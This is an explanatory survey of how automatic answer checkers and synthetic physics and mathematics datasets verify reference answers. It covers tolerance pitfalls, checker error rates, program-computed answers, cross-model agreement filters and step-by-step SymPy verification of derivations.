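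The bound assumes exact arithmetic, but most numerical checks use floating-point numbers, which usually keep about 16 significant digits. Rounding can hide a real difference, as when 10¹⁶ + 1 comes out as 10¹⁶. It can also make equal formulas give slightly different values, so a checker has to allow a tolerance. But the lemma limits only the number of points where the difference is exactly zero, not the number where it is small. For example, a sample's answer of 1.000000001x differs from a reference of x everywhere except at zero, yet it would pass every test that allows a difference of 0.002%.

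The lemma also does not apply to functions in general, because they have no degree and may have infinitely many zeros. The function sin πx is zero at every integer, so testing it at integers, no matter how many, will never distinguish it from zero. Čertík and Meurer, both SymPy developers, discuss this problem in *Equivalence test* (2015). Čertík's code divides random integers by a fixed number to get fractions, because testing only integers could miss differences.

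Some developers warn that a positive result may be wrong. In *Mathematical equality of objects or expression in SymPy*, Meurer explains that SymPy's "equals" method can mistakenly return "True" because random numerical testing doesn't prove that two expressions are equal. Wolfram Research gives a similar warning about its numerical test, using the difference between π and an algebraic number (a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients) fitted to the first 10,000 digits of π. The test may report that this difference is zero, which is impossible because π is not algebraic.

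### Domains, lost roots and tolerances

Failures on contrived numbers matter little for a training set, but some failures involve formulas that any student might write. For example, √(x²) and x agree at every positive test point, so a checker that draws only positive values will always accept one for the other. At x = −3, however, √(x²) is 3. Whether this counts as an error depends on what x stands for. The two answers are interchangeable if x is a length, which is never negative, but if x is a velocity along a line, it can be negative, and √(x²) gives only the speed, not the direction.

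The result of a symbolic comparison can depend on what the software assumes about the sign of a variable. If the developer declares x positive, SymPy reduces √(x²) to x. Without that declaration, it leaves the root alone, so a comparison with x fails even when x is a length and the answer is correct. The problem statement may never mention the sign, so somebody has to supply the assumption. The rule √a · √b = √(ab) also depends on sign. It holds for positive numbers, but if a and b are both −1, the left side is −1 and the right side is 1. Software that applies the rule to variables of unknown sign can therefore mark a false equation as true.

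Dividing both sides of an equation can lose a solution. The equation x² = x has two solutions, 0 and 1. Dividing by x leaves x = 1, and the solution x = 0 has gone. A comparison of formulas gives no warning, because x²/x simplifies to x and the two agree at every random point except the unlikely value 0. If the reference is the set {0, 1}, a comparison of sets will reject the incomplete answer {1}. Some checkers instead substitute the sample's answer into the original equation, and there x = 1 passes because it is a genuine solution. If whoever wrote the reference also divided by x, the checker will accept {1} and reject the complete answer. (Whether a machine can check the division itself is a question about the steps of a derivation, which a later section takes up.)

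Tolerances fail when they do not suit the size of the answer. An absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁶ accepts any number within 0.000001 of the reference. If the reference is 3 × 10⁻⁹, it accepts zero, 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is a hundred times too large, and −3 × 10⁻⁹, which has the wrong sign. Physics problems in standard units often have such small answers. The wavelength of green light is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ metres, so this tolerance would accept zero. Rounding to six decimal places has much the same effect, since 3 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁷ both become zero. CAMEL-AI's *MathVerifier*, a tool that builds on Math-Verify, has a rounding setting that defaults to 6.

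A relative tolerance scales with the reference answer and avoids this problem, but it can accept wrong answers to counting problems. With a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, or 0.01%, a checker accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000. That is reasonable for a distance in metres, but not for the number of ways to arrange a set of books. A relative tolerance also leaves no room for rounding error when the reference answer is zero, because any percentage of zero is zero.

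Checkers can contain other allowances that a developer may not know about. In ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, part of a framework for training language models, the numerical comparison accepts the reference answer, and also that answer divided or multiplied by 100. The aim is to treat 50% and 0.5 as the same answer. But the code applies the rule to any number, so if the correct answer is 5 metres, it also accepts 500 and 0.05, and an answer that confuses metres with centimetres would pass.

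### How often answer checkers err

Measuring these errors normally requires a person to decide which answers are correct. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoids this by rewriting reference answers in ways that are known to either preserve or change their meaning. Rejecting a rewrite that preserves the meaning, such as ½ written with a different fraction command, is a false negative, and accepting one that changes it, such as adding 1 to a number, is a false positive. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers.

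Two of the four checkers are configurations of Math-Verify, one that looks for LaTeX and one that looks for plain expressions such as "1/2". Another cleans up the text and compares strings without doing any algebra. The last tries an exact string match, then a numerical comparison, then SymPy. Xin scored each checker only on the answer forms it is supposed to handle. The string checker accepted 95.2% of the meaning-preserving rewrites, the cascade of three tests 87.3%, Math-Verify for LaTeX 79.9%, and Math-Verify for plain expressions 53.8%.

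The method that does no mathematics ranked first partly because the scoring rule did not count its failures on sets or unreduced fractions such as 12/36, which are outside its stated scope. The table includes those failures, with an asterisk wherever a form is outside a checker's stated scope.

| Share of correct rewrites rejected | Math-Verify, LaTeX | Math-Verify, plain | String comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
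| Extra spaces or punctuation | 37.2% | 50.0% | 4.4% |
| Square roots in another notation | 0.2% | 31.4%* | 35.1% |
| Sets | 37.5% | 97.5%* | 100%* |
| Unreduced fractions | 0.0% | 100%* | 100%* |

The string checker also rejected 25.4% of rewrites that exchanged a fraction for another form, such as a decimal, and the plain version of Math-Verify rejected 19.1%. The cascade's verdicts on meaning-preserving rewrites were all correct, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of them, and it never returned one on a set or an unreduced fraction. If a pipeline records every missing verdict as "wrong", these become false negatives.

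Xin stresses that spaces and punctuation cause 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's LaTeX version. Adding a full stop after ½ was enough to change its result. But the 93.0% figure depends on the mix of rewrites tested, about half of which involved spaces or punctuation. The checker rejected sets slightly more often, but they contributed little to its total failures because the audit included few of them. Real models don't produce every kind of rewrite equally often, so the overall percentages don't predict how many correct answers a checker would reject in training.

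For some answer forms, the right verdict depends on the developer's instructions, so Xin reports how often the checkers accepted them without counting rejections as errors. The LaTeX version of Math-Verify and the string checker accepted every answer with a unit after the number, and the plain version accepted half of them. The LaTeX version accepted every answer in scientific notation and every percentage, while the plain version and the string checker accepted none.

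False positives were rarer and easier to explain. Three of the checkers rejected every number that was off by one. The cascade uses a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, so it rejected all such numbers when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted them all from 10,000 upward. Its average error rate of 16% does not show this pattern.

Studies of real model output also find that answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that on mathematics problems, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers accept only 86–93% of all correct answers. On general science questions, the checkers accept only 35–58% of correct answers. In another study that their survey covers, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. These were most often rejected because their language, formatting or notation differed from the reference answer.

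Even a fairly good checker can produce a share that high. If a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and no wrong ones, and the generator is right half the time, 9% of the rejected samples are correct. If the generator is right 90% of the time, 47% of them are. As models improve, correct answers in unusual notation therefore make up a growing share of the samples labeled wrong. This matters little to a developer who keeps only the accepted samples, except that the dataset will have too few sets, matrices and other forms that the checker handles badly. It matters more in reinforcement learning, where the rejected samples are also used to update the model.

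The choice of checker can also distort comparisons between models. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (Hugging Face, February 2025) describes what happened when the company switched to Math-Verify for a public ranking of 3,751 models. The old checker required each response to end with a set phrase, and failed to read intervals, matrices and percentages. It reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to the number 0. After the switch, the average model was credited with solving 61 more of the 1,324 problems, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. Scores for the DeepSeek family almost tripled, because those models put their answers in a LaTeX box from which the old checker could not extract them.

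### Faults in the algebra software

Computer algebra systems are large programs and have bugs. A bug can produce a wrong result, whereas a missing rule only leaves a formula unsimplified. Shalyt and colleagues report that WolframAlpha, an online system, gave a wrong value for the limit in one of their problems. A developer who used that output as the reference would reject every correct sample and accept any with the same wrong value.

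*Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (Padhi, 2026) describes a failure in a more specialised tool, a computer algebra library's routine for creative telescoping, which is a technique for finding equations that sums and integrals satisfy. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs and code, and Padhi ran the computations and checked the results. Padhi tried each new tool on a solved problem before using it on an open one, and found that the routine failed on the examples in the library's own documentation. Without that test, a failure on an open problem would have looked like a fact about the mathematics.

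The code around an algebra system can also corrupt its results. In one of Padhi's computations, a division in floating-point arithmetic corrupted every entry in a table of numbers, and the program then reported that no solution existed at any size. In another, the code converted fractions to whole numbers by dropping the part after the decimal point, so a correct equation with coefficients such as 3/2 failed the check against its own data. Neither fault produced an error message, and Padhi found both by comparing results with independently known values.

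The version of a supporting package can change a label. Math-Verify uses the package ANTLR to parse LaTeX, and Ecosyste.ms lists three ANTLR versions that work with Math-Verify. Xin used a single version throughout the audit because behaviour differs between versions.

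## How are synthetic physics problems given checkable answers?

Unlike a textbook problem, a newly generated physics problem doesn't come with a reference answer, so the developer has to produce one along with the problem, usually with a language model. At this stage, the sample is the problem together with its solution. Once the developer accepts the sample, its answer becomes the reference for every later attempt. A wrong reference is worse than a wrong attempt because it can corrupt the labels of all those later attempts.

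### Formulas written as programs

*Infinite Problem Generator* (Sharan, Hebbale and Kumar, 2026) uses a program to compute each problem's reference answer. The method starts with 165 mechanics problems and solutions from an Indian textbook. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, turns a list of formulas into a library of Python functions, so that v = u + at becomes a function that takes u, a and t and returns v. For each textbook problem, a second model lists the variables with plausible ranges and invents new settings, so a problem about the angular acceleration of a pulley might become one about a tyre or a fishing reel. This second model then picks three to five formulas, writes a new problem around them, gives values for all but one quantity, and writes a program that computes the missing quantity with functions from the library.

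The generator accepts a problem if its program runs without an error and returns a finite number that satisfies basic limits on sign and size (a time must be positive, for example). If the program fails, the model receives the error message and tries again. An accepted problem takes 22 to 122 calls to the model.

Suppose the generator writes this problem: a ball leaves the edge of a 30-metre cliff at 20 metres per second, 45° above the horizontal, and the student must find how far from the foot of the cliff it lands. The model picks the formula for level ground:

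```python
def projectile_range(v, theta):
    return v**2 * math.sin(2 * theta) / 9.8

def solve():
    return projectile_range(20, math.radians(45))
```

The program runs and returns 40.8 metres, which meets all three conditions because it is finite, positive and reasonable for a thrown ball. But the ball lands about 61 metres away, because it keeps moving forward while it falls past the edge. The model's instructions require it to choose formulas that fit the situation, but none of the conditions tests whether it did.

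The generator produced 1,415 candidates. Sharan and colleagues removed 80 that used fewer than two formulas, which made them too easy, and kept 1,335. They report a "verification success rate" of 99.85%, because all but two of the 1,335 programs returned a finite number. No acceptance condition compares the answer with one obtained independently, so the 99.85% measures how often the programs ran, after repeated attempts to make them run, and not how often the physics was right. Sharan and colleagues acknowledge that some accepted problems may be physically implausible.

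The researchers did run one independent comparison after building the dataset. The model Qwen3-14B tried 123 of the problems and matched the reference answer on 43, or 35%. On 123 problems from a benchmark based on India's engineering entrance examination, it got 48% right. The researchers take the lower score as a sign that their problems are demanding. Wrong reference answers would also lower the score, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations because nobody checked which answer was right when the model and the reference differed.

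Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TIRE*, also compute reference answers with programs, but require two kinds of agreement. A model extracts formulas from existing physics problems, along with the conditions under which each formula applies. It turns each formula into a program and writes tests whose expected values come from the formula, and the researchers keep only the programs that pass. They run each program on chosen values to fix the answer before a model writes a matching question. A separate teacher model then solves the question from its text alone, and the problem stays in the dataset if the teacher's answer is within 5% of the program's.

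This last comparison would probably remove the cliff problem, because a competent teacher would read about the cliff and get 61 metres, which disagrees with the recorded answer. But the margin is wide enough for some physics errors to pass. The Newtonian formula for kinetic energy, for instance, is only 3% too low at a fifth of the speed of light.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the questions made sense, which the Infinite Problem Generator's success rate does not measure. For problems derived from one of their two sources, an LLM judge rejected questions with meaningless values, inconsistent units or impossible scenarios. It kept 4,553 of 5,911 and rejected the other 23%, although every program had run successfully. Some of those rejections may have been mistakes, but the proportion is far above the 0.15% that failed the test for finite numbers.

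The teacher sometimes reproduces the answer of a program that failed a test. Wu and colleagues obtained 2,256 such problems when they left out the tests. Many of these answers may be right, since models often write faulty tests, and a program can also be wrong only on inputs that the problem doesn't use. A model trained on a dataset that included these problems averaged 70.1% on four physics benchmarks, compared with 71.5% for the full method. The average was 67.8% when the teacher wrote both the problems and the reference answers, with no program, and then had to reproduce its own answers. The datasets also contained different problems, so the differences in score don't directly measure how many reference answers were wrong.

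### Answers written as functions

Calculations in quantum field theory, which describes particles and their interactions, often end in long formulas that have many equivalent forms. This makes them awkward for the answer checkers described earlier. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (Woodward, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks answers numerically. Each problem in its dataset, VerifiableQFT, includes the first lines of a Python function, which the model being tested has to complete so that it computes the result. The verifier runs this function and a reference function on the same test inputs, typically five, and accepts the sample if every pair of outputs differs by no more than 10⁻⁶. A problem without parameters gets one test, and a hard problem may get ten.

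This is a version of the test at random points, except that a language model chooses the points and the sample is already code, so no software has to read LaTeX. The method needs an output that a computer can compare, and Woodward and colleagues allow five types of task:

| Type of task | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct calculation | Evaluate an integral to find a constant |
| Hidden coefficient | Find the number C in a result of the form F = C·v |
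| Ratio or comparison | Find the relative sign of two scattering amplitudes |
| Classification | Choose "scalar" or "pseudoscalar" for a particle |
| Consistency check | Decide whether a Hamiltonian, the operator for energy, is Hermitian, as it must be for energies to be real |

The researchers started with only numerical predictions and added the other types because these covered too little of the subject on their own. Hidden coefficients are the most common type and account for 54 of the 80 problems in the easy validation set.

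The researchers give a Gemini model a topic and a difficulty, and it writes the problem, a full solution, the reference function and the test inputs. Models then grade the result for clarity, completeness and quality of explanation, and for hard problems they also grade the test inputs. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote and graded the easy and medium problems. GPT-5 then tries to solve the problems graded "excellent" on every criterion. An easy or medium problem stays if GPT-5 matches the reference on its only attempt, and a hard problem stays if at least one of three attempts matches.

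| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 1,452 | 1,650 | 1,500 | 4,602 |
| Passed quality grading | 1,350 | 1,441 | 908 | 3,699 |
| Also solved by GPT-5 | 1,106 | 1,092 | 631 | 2,829 |

GPT-5's answer differed from the reference on 18% of the easy problems that had passed the grading, 24% of the medium ones and 31% of the hard ones. Each mismatch means that GPT-5 made a mistake, the reference was wrong, or the problem was ambiguous. The researchers drop the problem in every case, reasoning that anything too hard for GPT-5 is also too hard for the small models they want to train. That is sensible for their purpose, but a developer who did the same when training a model stronger than GPT-5 would lose the most useful problems.

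### When two models agree

Woodward and colleagues argue that false positives are highly improbable, because a wrong function would have to match the reference to within 10⁻⁶ on every test input by accident. This is a good argument for a function of several continuous variables, such as a scattering rate that depends on energy and angle, but it is weaker for a problem with no parameters. In one of their easy problems, F measures how strongly a current creates a certain massless particle, and the task is to find C in F = C·v. The answer is C = 1, and there is only one test, which a model could pass by guessing or through two sign errors that cancel. A yes-or-no task is even easier to guess, although the researchers say they have not seen this happen in practice.

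The argument also concerns only agreement with the reference, which may be wrong. Confidence in the references depends on the earlier agreement between Gemini and GPT-5, which the researchers use as a "proxy for ground truth" because they assume two models rarely make the same error.

The formula for the share of accepted samples that are correct shows how much the filter depends on this assumption. Here the reference solution is the sample and GPT-5's answer is the verifier. Early in the project, the researchers found that fewer than 5% of the problems written by Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ambiguous statement or a wrong solution. Suppose that 5% of the references are wrong and that GPT-5 reproduces 85% of the correct ones. If GPT-5 also reproduces 1% of the wrong ones, about 0.06% of the surviving references are wrong. If it reproduces 30% of the wrong ones, because both models learned the same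 misconception or read an ambiguous sentence the same way, 1.8% of the surviving references are wrong. The filter would then remove most of the errors, and the remaining ones would be those that models tend to share.

Allowing three attempts on hard problems gives GPT-5 more chances to repeat a mistake in the reference answer. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of repeating it, at least one of the three will do so 66% of the time. The researchers allow three attempts because GPT-5 reaches some correct references only sometimes, and the extra attempts keep more of them.

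Woodward and colleagues also measured how often the verifier failed. In 91 of 140,058 graded attempts (0.065%), the reference function did not work or the grading software could not handle the output. They treat this rate as an upper limit on the false negatives that the verifier causes, but it covers only failures that produce an error. If a reference function runs without error but returns the wrong number, the verifier also rejects correct attempts, and the 91 failures do not include those rejections.

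### Conventions and faulty tests

Two physicists can solve the same problem correctly and get different numbers if they use different conventions. If a ball is falling at 10 metres per second, its vertical velocity is −10 if upward is positive and +10 if downward is positive. Quantum field theory has many such choices. Some physicists give time a plus sign and space a minus sign when they compute distances in spacetime, and others do the reverse. The square of a particle's momentum in spacetime is m² in one convention and −m² in the other, where m is the mass. Conventions for the Fourier transform, which breaks a function into waves, differ by factors of 2π. A verifier that compares numbers will reject a correct answer that uses a different convention from the reference answer.

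In VerifiableQFT, the model that writes a problem also adds a list of conventions where they are needed. In a small number of problems, this list revealed so much of the method that little work remained. Woodward and colleagues noticed this only after they had trained a model. When they corrected the lists, validation accuracy fell from about 60% to 54%. The labels had been accurate in that the answers were right, but reaching those answers had taken less physics than the researchers thought.

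One of their published examples shows how easily a list of conventions can leak part of the solution. The list includes the approximation Γ(−1 + ε/2) ≈ −2/ε, where Γ is the gamma function. This is a mathematical fact, not a convention, and deriving it is part of the calculation. For future datasets, the researchers recommend one fixed list of conventions for every problem, which could not leak the solution to any particular one.

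The researchers also first drew the test inputs at random, and many were physically impossible. Suppose a particle of mass M decays into two particles of mass m each. In units where c = 1, each has momentum √(M²/4 − m²). If M = 1 and m = 3, the decay can't happen and the number under the root is negative. One correct program may return an imaginary number, another may return zero, and a third may crash. Comparing their outputs then tests how each program handles a meaningless input, and can reject a correct solution. The researchers now instruct the model to choose inputs within physical limits.

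In another case, the reference function gave valid answers for only some of the test inputs, so the verifier rejected more complete functions from other models because their outputs didn't match the reference. The researchers found this while analysing results. They corrected or deleted the few faulty problems they discovered, nearly all written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and say that some errors must remain.

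The labels are still good enough to train on. Woodward and colleagues used the easy problems to train two copies of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, one by RLVR and the other by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate solutions that a stronger model wrote and the verifier accepted.

| Average accuracy | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
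| Easy synthetic problems | 39.4% | 54.1% | 58.4% |
| Medium synthetic problems | 26.7% | 43.2% | 45.4% |
| Hard synthetic problems | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Adapted from textbooks and courses | 8.8% | 14.4% | 10.1% |
| Adapted from research manuscripts | 19.1% | 25.0% | 19.5% |
| TPBench, a private benchmark written by people | 25.7% | 31.4% | 29.0% |

The gains on TPBench are the most informative, because its answers did not come from the same models. If most of the training labels had been wrong, reinforcement learning would probably not have raised that score by nearly six points. But the score could have risen this much even if a few per cent of the labels were wrong.

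### Programs checked against a published problem

*SymPyBench* (Imani, Moon and colleagues, 2026) starts from openly licensed undergraduate problems. A Llama model rewrites each problem in a standard form that lists its inputs, constants and expected answers with their units. The model then replaces the numbers in the text with placeholders and writes a program that computes the answer from any set of inputs. The researchers run the program on the original numbers and keep it if it reproduces the expected answer. About 88% of the programs pass. They then vary the numbers and wording of the surviving problems to produce 15,045 instances.

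This design checks each program against an expected answer, which the Infinite Problem Generator lacks. If the program for the cliff problem used the formula for level ground, it would return 41 metres instead of the original solution's 61, and the researchers would discard the program. But the comparison uses only one set of numbers. If the original problem asks how far a car travels from rest during one second of steady acceleration, a program that computes ½at instead of ½at² gives the right answer. It gives the wrong answer for almost every other duration, and those wrong answers would become the references for the new versions.

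A unit check could catch this mistake, because ½at is a speed, not a distance. Imani and colleagues use Pint, a software package that tracks units. But all three programs printed in their paper use Pint to convert the inputs to standard units, then strip the units off and calculate with plain numbers. Pint can't detect a formula with the wrong dimensions in such code.

Some questions are multiple choice with formulas as the options. For these, a model writes a formula for the correct option, and the researchers compare its results with the program's on about 20 random sets of inputs. This test would distinguish ½at from ½at², but it would miss a mistake that the program and the formula share.

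Changing the numbers can also produce a problem that makes no physical sense, even if the program is right. The researchers typically vary each input by 20% to 50%. One of the paper's examples is about the electric field around an atomic nucleus that "contains 1.3 protons". The program multiplies 1.3 by the charge of a proton and returns a field, although no such nucleus exists.

Inputs that are reasonable individually may be impossible together. In another example from the paper, about an electric winch, the program multiplies current by voltage to get the power the motor consumes, subtracts the power used in lifting, and calculates the motor's resistance from the difference. The paper prints four sets of inputs. Combining the current and voltage from one set (13.7 amperes and 105 volts) with the heaviest load, longest distance and shortest time from the others gives a motor that consumes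 1,439 watts but uses 2,529 watts for lifting. The program would return a resistance of −5.8 ohms without an error message. None of the four printed sets has this fault, but varying each number separately doesn't prevent it.

Imani and colleagues say that people reviewed every problem by hand. The 1.3 protons suggest that the reviewers missed some faults, or that they checked the templates but not every set of numbers inserted into them.

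### What a number leaves out

Much of theoretical physics consists of derivations, where the result is the argument itself. To make a derivation checkable, these methods replace it with an answer that a program can compare. Woodward and colleagues instruct the generating model never to write "show that" and to use "determine", "find" or "identify" instead. If parts of a calculation cancel, the problem must not reveal the cancellation, and its answer must be only the coefficient that survives.

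The new wording often gives away part of the answer. To derive how far a ball travels over level ground, a student must decide to ignore air resistance, treat the horizontal and vertical motion separately, and discover that the distance grows with the square of the speed. As a hidden-coefficient task, the problem becomes "find C in R = C·v² sin 2θ / g", where the answer is 1. The question now contains the assumptions and the form of the result.

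A problem on an advanced topic may need very little physics. One postgraduate problem in VerifiableQFT gives a formula for the scattering of four gluons, the particles that carry the strong force, and the solver must find how the result changes when a quantity belonging to the first gluon is multiplied by z. That quantity appears four times in the numerator and twice in the denominator, so a student who has never heard of gluons can find by counting that the result is multiplied by z². Before training, the small model solved 49% of the easy problems on postgraduate topics and 33% of those on advanced undergraduate topics. The researchers suspect that the generating model compensated for difficult topics by writing simple problems.

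Asking for a function also requires the model to copy its result into code correctly, which has nothing to do with physics. In one rejected attempt, the model correctly derived a coefficient of 1/4 but typed 1/3 into its code, so the attempt was labeled wrong even though the derivation was right. Woodward and colleagues had another language model classify the errors in rejected attempts on the 20 problems that improved most with fine-tuning. It found an average of 0.19 serious errors of this kind per rejected attempt before fine-tuning and 0.29 after.

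The conversion can even change the problem. Many integrals in quantum field theory are infinite, and physicists handle them by calculating in 4 − ε dimensions, where the infinite part appears as a term proportional to 1/ε. In one exercise from the researchers' collection, the student must show that one such infinity cancels and that the remaining one matches an infinity in a simpler theory for low energies. That match is the point of the exercise, but the converted version requires two coefficients of 1/ε and leaves out the simpler theory.

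It also uses a different integral. In the original, the term that cancels the infinity is a fixed number times 1/ε, whereas the infinite part of the new integral depends on the particles' masses. The researchers did not ask GPT-5 to solve problems adapted from human sources because they treat the human solutions as valid. However, the human solution to this exercise does not answer the converted problem. Gemini 3 Pro still scored the new version's match to the original at 95, or "excellent", and called it a faithful adaptation.

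## Can a machine check the steps of a derivation as well as its answer?

A check that compares only the final answer with a reference accepts any derivation that ends correctly, even if one of its steps is wrong. For example, crossing out the two sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the same method wrongly turns 13/34 into 1/4. This doesn't matter to a developer who needs only the number, but a model trained on the written solution also learns the invalid method.

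### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Some errors don't change the final answer. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution that gets a probability of 9/20 when the correct value is 7/22. The question asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 29 for both fractions.

A model can also reach the right answer by luck. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes a model's solution to a puzzle about four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, one of which is counterfeit. The model begins by weighing the two lightest coins against the two heaviest. This can't single out the counterfeit, because the sides would differ even if every coin were genuine. The model still correctly answers that the minimum number of weighings is two.

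Mang and colleagues measured how often this happens in mathematics. They trained a 4-billion-parameter version of the model Qwen3 with rewards for correct final answers alone, and four annotators read its solutions to problems from four benchmarks. Of the 403 solutions with a correct answer, the annotators judged 152, or 38%, to be flawed. The researchers distinguish six kinds of flaw:

| Kind of flaw | Example | Cases |
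|---|---|---|
| Rule inferred from a few cases | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then concludes that n² + n is always even | 21 |
| Error that does not affect the answer | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |
| Unchecked condition | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Unproved assumption | Assumes that the largest possible triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
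| Numerical coincidence | Crosses out the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Miracle step | Writes x = 1003 after confused working, with no justification | 21 |

Miracle steps may come from the model remembering answers it has seen before. The researchers made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. The difference fits this explanation, but the researchers note that the link is only a correlation.

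Flawed reasoning made up a larger share of the correct answers on harder problems. In the pooled solutions of this model and a second, differently trained one, the share was 14% on MATH500 and 53% on OlympiadBench, a harder collection. The formula for the share of accepted samples that are correct helps explain the pattern if we count solutions with invalid reasoning as the wrong samples. Suppose that valid reasoning always reaches the right answer and invalid reasoning reaches it 10% of the time. If the model reasons validly 80% of the time, about 2% of its correct answers have invalid reasoning. If it reasons validly 20% of the time, the share is about 29%.

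Ye and colleagues report flawed reasoning in 26% of correct answers from another small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but they used the language model Claude as the judge, and such judges can be too strict. When Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the same 403 solutions as the annotators, it flagged 185 as flawed, including 41 that the annotators considered sound. It missed only eight that the annotators considered flawed.

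Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, studied much stronger models on physics. They took 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and collected one solution to each question from each of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers also reviewed 99 questions closely and found that 16 had wrong or physically defective reference answers that needed correcting. Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the correct answer, but 24 of those (16%) contained a false step.

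The argument for the answer failed in only two of the 24. In one, the model had to say how a mute changes the sound of a violin. It explained why an amplitude goes down, but the question was about a resonance frequency, which also goes down. In the other, the model had to count a theory's eigenvalues below 14. It wrongly claimed that two of them were identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, so both lie below 14 and the count was still right.

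The errors in the other 22 solutions were less serious. Eight occurred in attempts that the model abandoned or repaired, and seven in side remarks that did not affect the answer. The remaining seven were slips in arithmetic or algebra that left the result unchanged. In one, the same sign error occurred twice and cancelled.

### When does a step count as wrong?

The 38% in mathematics and the 16% in physics are based on different definitions of an error. Yeadon and colleagues count a step as an error only if it asserts something false, so they don't count plausible claims that lack proof. They do count false claims that the solution later corrects. Mang and colleagues count missing justifications, but they told Gemini not to count mistakes that the solution itself corrects.

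These choices affect a large share of the cases. Rules inferred from a few examples, unchecked conditions and unproved assumptions account for 73 of the 131 cases in the mathematics table. Many of these solutions may lack a proof without stating anything false, and Yeadon and colleagues would not count such a gap. Mang and colleagues' instructions would exclude at least some of the eight physics errors that the model abandoned or repaired. Model strength also explains part of the difference, because a 4-billion-parameter model is far weaker than GPT-5.5.

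Even with a fixed definition, people and models disagree about where the errors are. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists annotate 174 of the solutions, and separately had two language models debate every one. The physicists and the models agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the answer was correct, but only 79.3% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. When both named a faulty step, they chose the same one about half the time. The lead author settled the label for 16 of the 24 solutions that had a correct answer but a false step.

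What counts as a correct derivation depends on what the developer wants the model to learn. A training set of proofs should exclude a solution that tests three cases and then claims a general rule. A training set of worked physics problems could keep a solution that divides by a mass without stating that the mass is nonzero, as physicists routinely do. It might also keep a mistake followed by its correction, because noticing mistakes is a useful skill.

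### Splitting a solution into scripts

In *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) built a verifier that checks steps with SymPy. They tested it on TPBench, a set of 57 original problems in high-energy physics and cosmology that range from undergraduate to research level. TPBench scores final answers by running them as Python functions, the method that Woodward and colleagues later automated. The step verifier instead chooses the best of 50 solutions to a problem without using the reference answer.

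The researchers first run the 50 answers on five test inputs and keep one solution from each group with identical outputs. A language model then grades each remaining solution. It divides the solution into numbered steps, writes and runs a SymPy script for each calculation, and compares the output with what the solution claims. If a script crashes, the model rewrites it. The model then scores the whole solution 0 or 1, considering the logic and the physics as well as the script results. It grades each solution ten times, and the solutions with the highest average go forward. If several remain, the model compares them in pairs to choose a winner.

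On average, the agent found 8.2 steps in a solution and wrote a script for 83% of them. That leaves one or two steps per solution that it judged without SymPy. Gao and colleagues summarise which kinds of mathematics the scripts can check:

| Can the scripts check it? | Kind of mathematics |
|---|---|
| Yes | Algebra with polynomials and their fractions; standard derivatives and integrals; residues (numbers that give the value of an integral around a point where a function becomes infinite) |
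| Partly | Approximations and limits |
| No | General calculations with tensors, the arrays of quantities that describe curved spacetime; advanced path integrals, which add up every possible history of a system |

Approximations are hard to check because they are not equalities. Replacing sin θ with θ is reasonable for a small angle, but a script that tests whether the two are equal will mark the step as wrong. A proper check has to include the assumption that θ is small and the accuracy the problem needs, and both may be missing from the solution.

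One of the published examples shows the method working well. The problem concerns clumps of dark matter, and one step requires the integral of X times a bell curve with standard deviation σ, from a value ν upwards. The solution gives

σ² / √(2π) · e^(−ν²/2σ²)

The agent wrote a script to compute the integral, and SymPy returned the solution's formula with σ in place of σ². Changing the units confirms that SymPy is right. If X, ν and σ all double, the integral should double, but the solution's version quadruples. The agent found a similar mistake in a second integral. It noted that some of the later algebra was consistent with these wrong values, and scored the solution 0. Comparing final answers would also have rejected the solution, but it would have needed a reference answer and would not have located the error.

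The agent also rejects some valid solutions. Gao and colleagues report that it penalised correct but advanced steps because it could not verify them. The chance of at least one such mistake grows with the length of the derivation. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of valid steps, independently, and one rejection is enough to fail a solution, it will fail about 15% of valid eight-step solutions.

### How much step checking helped

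On the 11 hardest problems, the verifier chose a correct solution 54.5% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 36.4% for majority vote, which picks the commonest of the 50 answers. That is six problems against four. The percentages for all three models that Gao and colleagues tested correspond to these numbers of problems:

| Model and difficulty | Problems | Majority vote | Model judges whole solution | Steps checked with SymPy | At least one of 50 correct |
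|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, level 5 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, level 4 | 14 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| o4-mini-high, level 5 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
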